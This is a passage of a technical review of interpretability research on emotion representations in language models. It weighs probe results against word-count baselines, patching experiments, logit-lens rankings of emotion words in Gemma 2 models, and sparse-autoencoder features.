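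Vocabulary may also explain much of a probe's accuracy on tasks unrelated to emotion. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used probes to sort exam-style questions by the kind of thinking they demand, from recalling facts to more complex reasoning. The probes reached 90 percent accuracy, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often it uses each word and how rare that word is in other texts, reached 73 percent without access to the model.

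Vocabulary is even more predictive in Hollowell's results, which average over 1,200 stories per emotion that avoid naming the emotion. In the vectors built from Gemma 2's embedding tables, without running any layers, the main direction correlates with human valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51, compared with 0.71 to 0.78 two thirds of the way through the models. A good part of the valence axis can therefore be recovered from vocabulary alone.

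Hollowell also split the story topics into two halves and tested whether an emotion's vector from one half could pick out the same emotion among all 171 in the other. Plain word counts did this as well as the model's own vectors, succeeding for 87.7 percent of the emotions in one direction and 88.3 percent in the other. Removing all single-word emotion names from the counts made no difference. Stories about grief evidently share many words besides "grief", and a classifier can recognize them by those words even when the topics are new.

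That is the clearest evidence that banning emotion names still leaves strong cues to the emotion in the other words. It doesn't transfer directly to Keeman's vignettes, because averaging over hundreds of stories brings out faint patterns that a single text of about 100 words may not show. Unlike Hollowell's stories, Keeman's vignettes are also paired with neutral ones on the same topics.

The link between word vectors and emotion was known before transformers. As Hollowell notes, psychologists had recovered human valence ratings from static word embeddings by 2017, and a 2016 analysis found valence, but not arousal, among the leading directions of such embeddings. Gemma's embedding tables show the same split between valence and arousal.

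### Signs of more than vocabulary

That split also hints at what the layers add. In the base Gemma 2 27B, the correlation with arousal rises from 0.18 in the embedding table to 0.67 at layer 31 of 46. Single words seem to carry more information about whether an event is pleasant than about how intense it is, and the model has to get the rest from context. But Hollowell doesn't count the arousal result as fully replicated, because it holds only in late layers and with the full set of emotions.

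In the study by Bollepally and colleagues, layer 11's advantage over word counts (TF-IDF) depends on the pair of emotions. The advantage is large when the situations differ in kind. Layer 11 separates "furious" from "grateful" with 98.0 percent accuracy, compared with 87.5 percent for TF-IDF, and "sad" from "hopeful" with 97.5 percent, compared with 88.1 percent. It does no better than TF-IDF on "afraid" and "terrified" (60.3 against 61.4 percent), where people would probably disagree about the label.

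These figures also count in Keeman's favour. The word-counting classifier got one text in eight wrong when telling furious texts from grateful ones, even though many of them name the emotion outright and it had hundreds of examples of each. Keeman's probes make practically no errors after training on about 150 texts without emotion words. A TF-IDF classifier would be unlikely to match that on the same vignettes, but nobody has published the comparison. A baseline of 0.95 would leave very little of the probes' accuracy for meaning to explain, far less than a baseline of 0.75 would.

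Sentences about injuries that don't hurt provide a more direct test. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction that represents pain, including grief and humiliation, in 25 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for sentences about painful situations and subtracted the average for control sentences about fear, anger, bad news, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. They then tested the direction on 100 sentences that describe an injury but state that the person feels no pain.

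Sentences about injuries that don't hurt scored between −0.4 and +0.3 on a standardized scale where painful sentences scored 0.7 to 0.9. If the direction responded only to words for injuries, the painless ones should have scored about as high. The data used to find the direction contained no sentences about painless injuries, so the direction couldn't have been fitted to the way "numb" changes the meaning of a wound. The models must have combined the injury with the statement that it doesn't hurt.

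The cancellation was incomplete. In every model the numb sentences still scored above all the other controls, so some response to injury words evidently remains. Tagliabue and colleagues suspect that the last token comes too soon after the negation for the model to have fully processed it.

In one of Tagliabue and colleagues' two datasets, the sentences follow a rigid template and differ in only one or two key words. The direction separates painful from control sentences in this dataset too, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94 on held-out data. The template rules out sentence length and structure as explanations, but the groups then differ only in their key words, which a test of vocabulary would need to keep the same. Tagliabue and colleagues also report results from the best layer of each model, so the numb sentences don't show how early the cancellation happens.

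Sofroniew and colleagues' experiment with two doses of Tylenol keeps the vocabulary almost constant and follows the signal through the layers, but it uses only one pair of prompts and tests only one emotion.

### Controls for interventions

Researchers sometimes answer the vocabulary objection by showing that a direction affects what the model does. Khan and colleagues show that such results need careful controls. They used Reddit comments to find directions for eight emotions in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, then tested whether the models rely on those directions to judge tweets as positive or negative.

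Removing everything along the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 9.7 in the larger one. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than one point. But removing the emotion directions also changed the activations more, because those directions accounted for 4.7 and 8.1 percent of the activations' squared length, and the random ones for less than 1 percent. When the researchers scaled the removal so that both changes were equally large, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than removing the random ones. On film reviews, no difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

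The emotion directions also contained between 41 and 67 percent of the direction that separates positive from negative texts. The models might therefore be using ordinary sentiment, so Khan and colleagues don't claim a mechanism specific to emotion. They recommend controls built from related data, because random directions are easy to outperform.

The natural control of that kind for Keeman's early signal would remove vocabulary information. A researcher could find the directions in layer 4 that best predict a text's word counts, remove them, and train a new detection probe on what is left. If the new probe succeeded, it would be using something else in layer 4. If it failed, the early signal would be hard to distinguish from a summary of the words, although removing word information from so early a layer might also damage whatever the model had built from it.

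### A test with the same words on both sides

So far, Keeman has shown that early detection doesn't depend on emotion names. The probes probably use more than simple word counts by the time detection reaches its ceiling, because they scored perfectly on held-out texts with matched partners. How much more is unknown, and the vivid texts suggest that the signal at layer 4 is less purely emotional than the one at layer 10. The firm evidence that models combine words into an emotional meaning comes from middle or late layers, or from studies that don't report the depth.

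The cleanest way to settle the matter is to give both texts exactly the same words. Consider these two sentences:

- The boy was by the window when the ball fell from the roof.
- The ball was by the window when the boy fell from the roof.

The first is mundane and the second is alarming, but they contain the same thirteen words. A TF-IDF classifier can't score above 0.5 on such pairs however it is trained, and neither can a probe on the average of the embeddings. If a probe on a later layer scores higher, the improvement has to come from how the words combine.

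Linguists have already used this design for grammar. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) uses the free word order of Greek to rearrange sentences while keeping their content, and trains a probe at each layer to recognize the arrangement. Information about syntax peaks in the middle layers. However, the most usual word order in Greek is also a particular order of subject, verb and object, so the probe could have been tracking either how usual the order was or the order itself. An emotional version would have a similar confound if, say, the human character always came second in the alarming sentences.

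A good set would therefore need several hundred pairs that vary the position of the crucial words, with ratings from human readers to confirm which member of each pair matters emotionally. Both members of a pair should be used for training or both for testing. The results should also be compared with a baseline that counts neighbouring word pairs, because "boy fell" is itself a clue that a very shallow combination of words could capture. Some pairs should separate the crucial words by a sentence or more, so that no short phrase reveals the answer.

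The result would probably be mixed. Suppose detection at layer 4 scored 1.00 on Keeman's vignettes but only 0.65 on the rearranged pairs, and didn't reach 0.95 on the pairs until layer 10. The early layers would then contain some emotional meaning along with a great deal of vocabulary, and the model would need more layers to detect emotional significance when the words gave fewer clues.

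## Whether detecting and identifying are two processes

Even if the rearranged sentences showed that the early signal reflects meaning, they would not establish Keeman's claim that a model detects emotional significance with one mechanism and identifies the emotion with another. A single process that draws gradually finer distinctions could also make "emotional" readable before "grief", if emotional texts differ more from neutral texts than from one another.

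### How one process can look like two

A hypothetical model represents each text as a point with two coordinates. At layer L, the grief texts scatter around (L, L/4), the rage texts around (L, −L/4) and the neutral texts around (0, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The centers of the grief and rage groups share a horizontal coordinate and differ in the vertical one. As L increases, the three centers move apart by the same proportion in both directions, and nothing else changes.

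For groups like these, the best linear probe has an AUROC of

Φ(d / √2),

where d is the distance between the groups along the direction the probe uses, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For detection, d is L, because both emotional groups lie L units to the right of the neutral one. For grief against rage, d is L/2.

| Layer | Centre of the grief texts | Emotional against neutral | Grief against rage |
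|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 0.5) | 0.921 | 0.760 |
| 4 | (4, 1) | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| 5 | (5, 1.25) | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| 8 | (8, 2) | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| 10 | (10, 2.5) | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Detection reaches a score of 1.000 at layer 5, where the categorization probe still misranks about one in 26 pairs of grief and rage texts. Categorization takes twice as many layers as detection to reach any given score. This model does not categorize emotion in a second step after detecting it, although the two curves alone might suggest that it does.

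The same map reproduces Keeman's result with keywords. Suppose emotion words expand the pattern, so that by the end of the model it has its layer 10 size for texts with keywords but only its layer 5 size for texts without them. Removing the keywords then lowers categorization from 1.000 to 0.961 and leaves detection at 1.000. This happens with only one mechanism, whereas Keeman's central finding is that removing keywords "selectively impairs one mechanism while leaving the other untouched". If larger models expand the pattern further, removing keywords lowers their categorization less, as Keeman observed. The same account fits the small classifier that detected emotion in AIPsy-Affect but couldn't name it.

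Keeman argues that detection comes first because it is the simpler computation. That may well be right, but the argument applies equally if a single process does both the detecting and the identifying, so it isn't evidence for two processes.

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) provides a little direct evidence of such an expansion. It compares eight emotional texts, each for a different emotion, such as hope, grief or rage. The average cosine similarity between the emotions falls from 0.94 at layer 13 to 0.88 at layer 22, so they become easier to tell apart with depth. However, with only one text per emotion, the change could reflect the texts' different subjects. A separate categorization step between the two layers would also lower the similarity.

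Texts that vary in intensity could distinguish the two accounts. Keeman's AIPsy-Affect collection includes 48 milder vignettes, in which the same kinds of situation have lower stakes or a less certain outcome. Keeman predicts that a detection signal should grow with intensity, while a categorization signal should stay about the same within each emotion, but has not tested this.

On the map at layer 8, intense grief lies at (8, 2), where the first coordinate measures how emotional it is and the second how recognizable it is as grief. If mild grief lay at (4, 1), the whole pattern would have shrunk by half, as we would expect from a single process. If it lay at (4, 2), it would be less emotional but just as recognizable as grief. A single process couldn't produce that result, because it can only expand or shrink the whole pattern.

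### A fairer comparison

The map shows only that one process could produce such curves. The detection and categorization scores also aren't comparable in several ways, which weakens Keeman's figures as evidence for two processes.

Chance for the averaged AUROC is 0.5, not Keeman's 12.5 percent, so having eight options instead of two doesn't lower the score by itself. Categorization is harder because texts about other emotions resemble grief texts more than neutral texts do, and the probe has fewer examples to learn from.

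Keeman's vignette set has 96 emotional texts but only 12 for each emotion. With a fifth of the texts held out for testing, the detection probe learns "emotional" from about 77 examples, while the categorization probe learns "grief" from nine or ten. Training on fewer examples makes a probe estimate its direction less precisely and make more errors on new texts, even if the model represents both properties equally well.

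A shortage of examples can't explain the whole gap, because the keyword-rich set has even fewer, ten per emotion, and the probes sort those almost perfectly. But a shortage matters more when the groups lie close together, as they probably do without keywords. A fair test would compare 12 grief vignettes with their 12 neutral partners, and then compare the same 12 with 12 about rage.

Keeman locates detection at the first layer where the score reaches the ceiling, but categorization at the layer with the highest score. The map also shows how much this difference can matter. If the imaginary model has 16 layers, the score for grief against rage keeps rising by tiny amounts until the last one, so Keeman's rules would put detection at layer 5 and categorization at layer 16. Using the first layer to reach 1.000 for both would put them at layers 5 and 10, which cuts the gap from eleven layers to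 five.

If detection and identification were measured with equal numbers of examples and the same rule, detection would probably still come first in Keeman's models, but by a smaller margin. A single process would also produce that order, so evidence for two mechanisms has to come from experiments that intervene in the model.

### Patching between the two kinds of text

Keeman's main causal evidence is a patching experiment. Keeman copied the residual stream at the final colon from the model's run on one text (the source) into its run on another (the target). In some pairs, both texts came from the same set. In others, the source was a keyword-rich text and the target was a vignette. The table gives the highest success rate in each condition and the layer where it occurred.

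| Model | Both keyword-rich | Both vignettes | Keyword-rich into vignette, same emotion | Keyword-rich into vignette, different emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, tuned | 75.0% (layer 11) | 44.6% (layer 12) | 87.5% (layer 11) | 100% (layer 9) |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 87.5% (layer 26) | 50.0% (layer 19) | 87.5% (layer 26) | 100% (layer 26) |
| Gemma 9B, base | 87.5% (layer 38) | 62.5% (layer 26) | 87.5% (layer 26) | 100% (layer 26) |

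Patches between the two sets succeed in 75 to 87.5 percent of the eight pairs that share an emotion. Patches from one emotion into another, such as rage into grief, succeed in all 17 pairs.

Keeman calls the higher rate for different emotions the key to interpreting the experiment. On this reading, the patch carries a general signal that the text matters emotionally, not a specific emotion such as rage or grief, and the signal helps the model's own categorization process classify the target text correctly. This would be good evidence for two mechanisms, because a signal from any emotion would help the model identify a different one.

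The interpretation of the results depends on what counts as a success, and the paper is inconsistent about this. In the description of the method and the caption of the results chart, Keeman defines a success as a shift in the model's answer towards the emotion of the source. But Keeman's interpretation makes sense only if a success means that the model correctly names the emotion of the target. If the source is rage and the target is grief, a success is a shift towards rage under the first definition and an answer of grief under the second.

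If success means a shift towards the source emotion, the patch makes the model answer "rage" to a vignette about grief. The patch then carries a specific emotion, the opposite of what Keeman concludes. This would also explain why patches with the same emotion do worse, since a model that already answers "grief" has little room to shift towards it.

If a success is a correct answer about the target, the model still answers "grief" about a grief text after receiving an activation from a rage text. The patch may have helped, or it may only have done no harm. Keeman doesn't report how often the model named the same 17 vignettes correctly without a patch, which we would need to know to tell the difference. A patch from a neutral text would be another useful control, since it should give no boost if the boost comes from emotional significance. It would also be odd for a patch with the correct emotion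 to help less than one with the wrong emotion.

Keeman more likely used the stated definition. In Tak and colleagues' similar experiment, patches from the middle layers onward usually made the model name the source's emotion. In Keeman's tuned 8B model, patches between keyword-rich texts work best at layer 26, as do both kinds of patch into vignettes. If the patches between keyword-rich texts transfer a specific emotion, it would be strange for a patch from the same set at the same layer to transfer only a general signal. Keeman has published the analysis code, so other researchers can check which definition it uses.

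The results also don't establish that different-emotion patches work better. A rate of 87.5 percent is seven successes out of eight, so the difference in each model in the table comes from one failure. If one of the 25 pairs fails at random, there is a 32 percent chance that it is one of the eight same-emotion pairs. The lower rate of 75 percent means two failures, and the chance that both would randomly be among those eight pairs is about 9 percent.

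The supposed transfer of a detection signal also works best at later layers than Keeman's account would suggest. In the tuned 8B model, detection is complete at layer 3, but the transfer works best at layer 26. By then, the activation at the colon holds far more information than detection alone.

Under the stated definition, the experiment still shows that an activation from a text that names rage can make the model identify rage in a vignette that names no emotion. Emotions conveyed by words and by situations therefore share a representation that the model uses. This supports Keeman's probe transfer results, but it isn't evidence for a separate detection mechanism.

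### What would show two processes

Neuropsychologists test whether two abilities depend on separate processes by looking for a *double dissociation*. In a language model, this would require one intervention that abolishes detection but spares categorization, and another that does the reverse.

Both results are necessary because damage usually affects the harder task first. Shrinking the map's pattern from its layer 10 size to its layer 4 size would lower the score for grief against rage to 0.921, but would lower detection only to 0.998. Damage to a single process would therefore produce a loss of categorization with detection intact. It would be much more informative if detection were lost and categorization remained, since no amount of shrinking can produce that result.

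What the intervention removes also matters. Erasing the map's horizontal coordinate would reduce a linear detection probe to chance but leave grief and rage as distinct as before. Erasing the vertical coordinate would make grief and rage indistinguishable but leave the probe's accuracy unchanged. This apparent double dissociation would not show that there are two processes, because a single process produced both coordinates. For the same reason, the claim by Keido Labs that detection and categorization occupy perpendicular directions would not establish two mechanisms, even if good data supported it. Researchers would need to disable the parts of the model that compute one property, such as particular attention heads, and check whether later layers still develop the other.

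A full double dissociation would count against part of Keeman's account. *Semantic Processing Precedes Affect Retrieval* (Storbeck, Robinson and McCourt, 2006) distinguishes two ways one process can precede another in human perception. The first process's priority is causal if the second needs its output, and only temporal if the two run independently and the first is faster.

Keeman describes categorization as mapping *detected affect* to a specific emotion. On this account, categorization depends on detection, so removing detection should ruin categorization too. If categorization survived, there might still be two processes, but categorization would not depend on detection.

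The causal version needs a different test. Researchers could remove the early detection signal, confirm that the model no longer names emotions correctly, and then replace the missing signal with one from a text expressing a different emotion. If a signal from a rage text allowed the model to recognize grief again, categorization would evidently need a general signal of emotional significance. Keeman's patching experiment is close to this, but it starts with the model's own signal intact.

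No published study appears to have carried out either test. Keeman's knockouts, for instance, scored only the naming of emotions. The nearest attempts by other researchers remove something emotional and measure one ability:

- Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, switched off the neurons and attention heads that contribute most to an emotion while the model was prompted to express it. Disabling just two to four neurons per layer sharply reduced the activation along that emotion's direction, and disabling up to 128 added little. They did not test whether the model could still tell emotional text from neutral text.
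- *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports the effect of removing a valence direction at every layer and token. Accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative fell by 5 to 37 percentage points across three models, compared with at most 0.88 points for random directions. The reported comparison doesn't include an ability that survived.
- Khan and colleagues removed eight emotion directions from Qwen models and measured the effect on classifying tweets as positive or negative.

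The last of these would be easy to extend. Khan and colleagues computed each emotion's direction by subtracting the average of the other seven, so whatever all eight share largely cancels out. Removing these directions should therefore damage categorization and, on Keeman's account, leave detection mostly intact. But they left neutral tweets out of the test, so they couldn't measure whether detection survived. They also didn't try removing what the emotions share and testing whether the model could still distinguish the emotions. Keido Labs has announced a version of Gemma with suppressed affect recognition, which could be used for this second test.

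Any such study would also need a measure of detection that isn't already at its maximum. On the map, halving the pattern at layer 10 leaves the detection score at 1.000, so a serious loss would go unnoticed. Researchers could use milder emotional texts, or report how many standard deviations separate the groups instead of the AUROC.

### The comparison with the human brain

Keeman also draws support from research on humans. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux proposed that the brain processes emotional input along two routes. A fast "low road" takes about 12 milliseconds to carry a crude signal from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, to the amygdala, which helps assess threats. A slower "high road" through the cortex takes about 40 milliseconds and identifies the input in more detail. The psychologist Robert Zajonc had already argued in 1980 that people can like or fear something before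 they know what it is. Keeman calls the comparison a structural analogy and doesn't claim that a model's layers correspond to brain regions.

Both ideas are disputed. Storbeck, Robinson and McCourt point out that LeDoux's rats with damaged visual cortex only had to tell light from dark. Distinguishing more complex stimuli seems to require the cortex. When researchers cooled the area of monkeys' visual cortex that identifies objects, the monkeys became worse at choosing food over inedible objects.

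*Emotion processing and the amygdala* (Pessoa and Adolphs, 2010) found no evidence that the fast route works for vision in primates. Neurons in the human amygdala generally first respond to images after about 200 milliseconds, and a patient without a functioning amygdala detected fearful faces at normal speed. But *Functional Evidence for a Dual Route to Amygdala* (Garrido, Barnes and colleagues, 2012) found that a model with a fast route explained recordings of human brain activity better than a model without one.

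Behavioural experiments have often found that people recognise what something is before they register whether it is pleasant or unpleasant. Storbeck and Robinson (2004), in *Preferences and Inferences in Encoding Visual Objects*, briefly showed people one word, then asked them to judge a second. People responded faster when both words belonged to the same category, such as animals, but not when they were merely both pleasant or both unpleasant. Pleasantness had an effect only when all the words came from one category. Nummenmaa, Hyönä and Calvo (2010), in *Semantic categorization precedes affective evaluation of visual scenes*, found that people looked towards a scene containing an animal faster than towards a pleasant or unpleasant one.

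Lai, Hagoort and Casasanto (2012), in *Affective Primacy vs. Cognitive Primacy*, got the opposite result. Their participants judged whether a scene was pleasant faster than whether it was indoors. For words, the order depended on the kind of judgment participants made about pictures in between. Lai and colleagues conclude that neither judgment always comes first, and that the order should be easy to change by making one of them harder. A difference in difficulty could likewise explain the order found by comparing an easy detection probe with a harder categorization probe.

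The analogy gives Keeman's claim almost no support, because the human evidence is divided and most of it concerns a different question. Zajonc and his critics disagree about whether people evaluate a thing before recognizing *what it is*, whereas Keeman asks whether models detect emotional significance before identifying *which emotion* a text conveys. A closer counterpart to Zajonc's claim would be that a model represents the kitchen scene as emotional before it represents that someone has died.

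## When emotion words become readable inside the model

A probe can separate grief from rage without showing how close the model is to producing the word "grief". To track the words themselves, Hollowell projected emotion vectors onto the vocabulary at every layer of six Gemma 2 models and recorded how high each emotion's own word ranked.

### Ranking an emotion's own word

The measurement uses the emotion vectors described earlier, which come from 205,200 stories about 171 emotions. The six models are base and tuned versions at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. All six process the same stories, and each layer has its own set of vectors.

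Each vector then goes through the two operations that Gemma normally applies only after its last layer, a normalization and the unembedding matrix W:

scores = W · [(1 + w) ⊙ v / √(mean(v²) + ε)]

Here v is the emotion vector, w is a list of weights the model learned in training, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The result is one score for each of the 256,000 tokens. If "sorrow" scores highest and "grief" comes next, "grief" has rank 2.

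The division scales the whole vector by a single number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A weak emotion vector therefore gives its word the same rank as a strong one that points in the same direction, so the rank doesn't measure how much the emotion contributes to the model's activity at that layer.

The test covers only the 140 of 171 emotion words that are single tokens, so it leaves out words such as "grief-stricken". Hollowell counts emotion words as readable from the first layer where the median rank of the 140 words falls below 10,000, roughly the top 4 percent of the vocabulary. A random direction would put a word near rank 128,000. The threshold is generous, since a word at rank 5,000 is far above chance but still has thousands of tokens ahead of it. By the final layer, the median word ranks in the top 50 in all six models.

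### From the first layer in small models, halfway up in the largest

Layer 0 here comes after the first transformer layer has run.

| Model | Number of layers | Median rank at layer 0 | First layer with the median in the top 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, base and tuned | 26 | 3,700 to 5,100 | 0 |
| 9B, base and tuned | 42 | 3,700 to 5,100 | 0 |
| 27B, base | 46 | 127,700 | 23 |
| 27B, tuned | 46 | 128,600 | 23 |

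In the 27B models, emotion words start at chance. Their median rank improves over the first half of the network, but at layer 21 it is still about 25,500 in the base version and 26,000 in the tuned one. At layer 23 it drops to about 6,300 and 3,700. Hollowell's earlier study of the base version, which reported slightly different ranks, found that the median fell sharply within one layer, from 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23.

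The four smaller models have no such jump. Their median rank never rises above 7,750, although individual emotions vary widely at layer 0 and some words are not readable there. With a threshold of 1,000, the median word would not count as readable at layer 0 in these models either. The contrast with the 27B models doesn't depend on the threshold, because a rank of 128,000 is near chance and a rank of 5,000 is far from it.

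Hollowell checked whether the method itself could have produced this contrast. The smaller models have shorter vectors, but random directions score near chance at all three sizes. The cleaning step, which removes directions that dominate in neutral dialogue, depends on the sample of dialogues used. Across 500 fresh samples, the words stayed readable from layer 0 in the smaller models and first became readable at layer 23 in both 27B models. Without cleaning, however, the median in the tuned 2B model rises to 14,800 at layer 0, so early readability in that model depends on the cleaning.

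Rare words don't explain the late start in the 27B models either. Hollowell found that word frequency explains only about 2 to 7 percent of the variation in when a word becomes readable in the base version. Even the most common third of the words don't become readable early.

The 9B result seems to contradict Keeman, who found that detection in the same two models reaches its ceiling only at layers 4 and 5. Hollowell's layer 0 corresponds to Keeman's layer 1, so emotion names appear to become readable before detection is complete.

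But the two measurements differ too much for this to be evidence against Keeman's order. Keeman's probe has to classify a single vignette, whereas each emotion vector averages over 1,200 stories, and the stories about grief can contain "sorrow" or "funeral". After only one layer, the model is probably linking such words to "grief" rather than inferring what happened in the story.

### Emotions arranged before their names are readable

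The 27B models' emotion vectors are already well organized in layers where the emotions' names are not yet readable. In the base version, Hollowell compared each emotion's ten nearest neighbours at every layer with its ten nearest at layer 31, two thirds of the way through the network. In the first 12 layers, an average of seven of the ten match, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. The model therefore places related emotions near one another more than ten layers before their names become readable. Part of this arrangement, including some of the valence axis, is already present in the embedding table.

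A comparison between models suggests what those early layers lack. Hollowell used four fifths of the emotions to fit a map from the base 2B model's emotion vectors to the base 27B model's, then used the map to predict the rest. The map could rotate or reflect the whole set and rescale it by one factor, but it could not adjust individual emotions. At layer 0, 97.1 percent of the predictions were closer to the correct emotion's vector than to any of the other 170.

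At layer 0 the two models arrange the emotions in much the same way, but the emotion names are readable in one and can be read only at chance level in the other. Rotating a set of vectors preserves the distances between them but changes which output words they point towards, so the models most likely differ in how the arrangement lines up with the output vocabulary. The early layers of the 27B model do distinguish the emotions.

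The arrangement in the early layers may largely reflect which words the stories share, since simple word counts, as described earlier, match stories by emotion about as well as the vectors do. The middle layers may then add whatever links each emotion to its name, so the early layers don't necessarily hold the names in some hidden form.

### The coincidence at layer 23

The arrangement of the emotions also settles at layer 23 in both 27B models. Hollowell measured this by computing the similarity between every pair of emotion vectors at each layer and comparing the resulting table with the table from layer 31. The arrangement counts as settled at the first layer where the agreement reaches 0.97 and stays there for three layers. In all 500 samples of neutral dialogue, the emotion words became readable within one layer of that point, and they did so at exactly that layer in 90 percent of samples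 for the base version and 76 percent for the tuned one.

In the smaller models, emotion words are readable from layer 0, but the arrangements settle later, at layer 7 in the 2B models and at layers 9 and 10 in the 9B models. This suggests that a model does not need a settled arrangement before it can name emotions.

The coincidence also depends on the threshold of 10,000. With stricter thresholds, the words become readable well after the arrangement has settled.

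| Threshold for the median word | First layer, both 27B models | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10,000 | 23 | 0.50 |
| Top 1,000 | 29 | 0.63 |
| Top 100 | 34 | 0.74 |

A stricter threshold can never give an earlier layer, so the direction of the change is expected. But the choice of 10,000 is arbitrary. Hollowell also tried setting a threshold for each model halfway between its early and late ranks on a logarithmic scale. This gave about 2,300 for the base version and 1,700 for the tuned one, and both models crossed their thresholds between layers 25 and 26.

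After the sudden improvement at layer 23, the median word takes another 11 layers to move from the top 10,000 to the top 100. One could therefore defend saying that the 27B models "label" an emotion at any point from halfway to three quarters of the way through their layers.

### What the projection can miss

These ranks describe an average direction, not a prediction by the model. When Gemma computes its next token, it projects the whole residual stream, which also carries grammar, topic and everything else in the context. An emotion vector is a difference between averages. Gemma's final normalization was not designed for such a vector, and it multiplies some entries by as much as 82. Hollowell tested the "guilty" vector at layer 31 of the base 27B model and found that "guilt" ranked first without the normalization but dropped out of the top five words with it.

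Some of the top tokens are still unrelated to the emotion when the normalization is left out. Hollowell projected 12 emotion vectors without normalization, two thirds of the way through each model, and had Claude judge whether at least two of the top five tokens related to the emotion. In each model, between seven and eleven of the 12 emotions passed. For "guilty" in the base 9B model, none of the five tokens related to guilt.

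The logit lens also becomes less reliable in layers further from the output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, an older open model. The tuned lens gave interpretable predictions before that layer by first applying a learned correction for each layer, which translates the activation into the coordinates the output step uses.

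This kind of correction can change the layer at which a word seems to appear. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a small transformer that completes "best" with its opposite, "worst". The ordinary lens shows the relevant processing only in layers 9 to 11, while a tuned lens shows it six layers earlier.

Hollowell argues that distance from the output can't by itself explain why emotion words become readable late in the 27B models, since the 9B models have nearly as many layers (42 versus 46) and their words are readable from layer 0. This is a good argument against a problem that affects all models equally, but it doesn't rule out one specific to the 27B models, such as the single entry in their residual stream whose values are far larger than the rest.

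Hollowell proposes fitting a tuned lens to all six models, which would directly test whether the projection causes the late start. If the emotion words appeared well before layer 23, the late start would be a product of the projection. If they didn't, the change at layer 23 would more likely reflect a change in the model itself.

Better lenses may not help with the earliest layers, though. The Jacobian lens, a newer method, estimates how a change at one layer typically affects the final layer, whereas the ordinary lens ignores the layers in between. *U-Space* (2026) cites evidence that this newer lens works best after the first third of the network. In the larger models that Keeman tested, detection is complete before that point, where even the Jacobian lens may miss an emotion's name.

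Finally, the Gemma 2 models differ in training as well as size. Google trained the 2B and 9B models by distillation, which means that they learned to reproduce a larger model's predictions, and trained the 27B model from scratch. The late start might come from this difference in training, and a comparison within this one family can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

### Responding to an emotion and naming it

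Individual features show more directly that a model can respond to an emotion without promoting its name. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and Oliveira (2026) used sparse autoencoders, as Shu and colleagues did, to study the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They chose from 131,072 features in one layer about halfway through each model.

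For 12 emotions, they wrote five short scenes each and looked for the features that responded most distinctively to each emotion's scenes. They then projected the features onto the vocabulary to see which words each one promotes. In Llama, three of the features that responded best turned out to promote words for settings and activities:

| Emotion in the scenes | Words promoted by the feature that responds most | Words promoted by a feature that names the emotion |
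|---|---|---|
| Boredom | wait, waiting, patience | boring, boredom, bored |
| Excitement | festival, concert, music, camping | excitement, excited |
| Confusion | street, city, sidewalk | clarify, misconception, confusion |

The difference affects what the model writes. When Presa and Oliveira steered with the "street" feature, the model produced scenes of people lost in a city, and a panel of five language models classified none of the seven outputs as confusion. They at first concluded that Llama's training blocked it from expressing confusion, but when they steered with the feature that promotes "confusion", the panel classified all three outputs as confusion. This second result is less certain than the first because the panel also tended to classify incoherent text as confusion, including six of seven outputs from a randomly chosen feature.

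Promoting an emotion's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to express that emotion. A feature that promotes "atmospheric" and "feeling" reliably produced scenes of awe, and one that promotes word endings such as "-lessly" produced horror, but a feature for "comedy" tended to produce embarrassment instead of amusement. In a second round with 15 more emotions, nine of the features that Presa and Oliveira found by their response to scenes produced the intended emotion. Responding to an emotion and expressing it therefore often go together, but evidence of one doesn't establish the other.

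Emotion vectors also respond to more than the emotions' names. Hollowell ran the vectors of the base 27B model over 47,274 ordinary documents and examined the 20 that activated each vector most. In 148 cases the document contained the emotion's name, but the vector peaked on that word in only nine. Many peaks fell on numerals or punctuation, as they did for random directions, so where a vector peaks is weak evidence of what it represents. Even so, a vector that detected only the emotion's name should have peaked on it far more often.

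Because of this separation, a probe could classify a scene as boredom by reading the "waiting" feature at a layer where the word "boredom" is still unreadable. The probe might be responding only to people waiting. With five scenes per emotion, a few boredom scenes set in queues would be enough to single out that feature.

Presa and Oliveira examined only one layer in each model, so their results don't show whether features that respond to an emotion appear in earlier layers than features that name it. Repeating the search at every layer, with more varied emotional scenes and matched neutral scenes, would show the order.

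## Where emotion representations sit relative to the output

Probes and vocabulary ranks show which layers carry an emotion signal, but the signal's position in the text also matters. A chatbot processes the user's whole message before it replies, and its activity at that point may already reflect the emotion of its reply. In the format used to study Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last token before the reply is the colon after "Assistant".

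### The colon before the reply

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a sensible reply would convey. In one, a relaxed-sounding user has had sharp chest pains for a few weeks but is sure they are nothing to worry about. Claude's reply sounds worried. It thanks the user for sharing this, then says bluntly how serious such pains can be.

The researchers had Claude write 20 tokens in reply to each prompt. They measured the activity of the emotion vectors at the punctuation mark ending the user's statement, at the colon, and on average over the reply. The reply values correlated more strongly with the values at the colon (0.87) than with those at the end of the user's statement (0.59). Squaring these correlations shows that the values at the colon account for about 76 percent of the variation in the reply values, and those at the end of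 the user's statement for about 35 percent.

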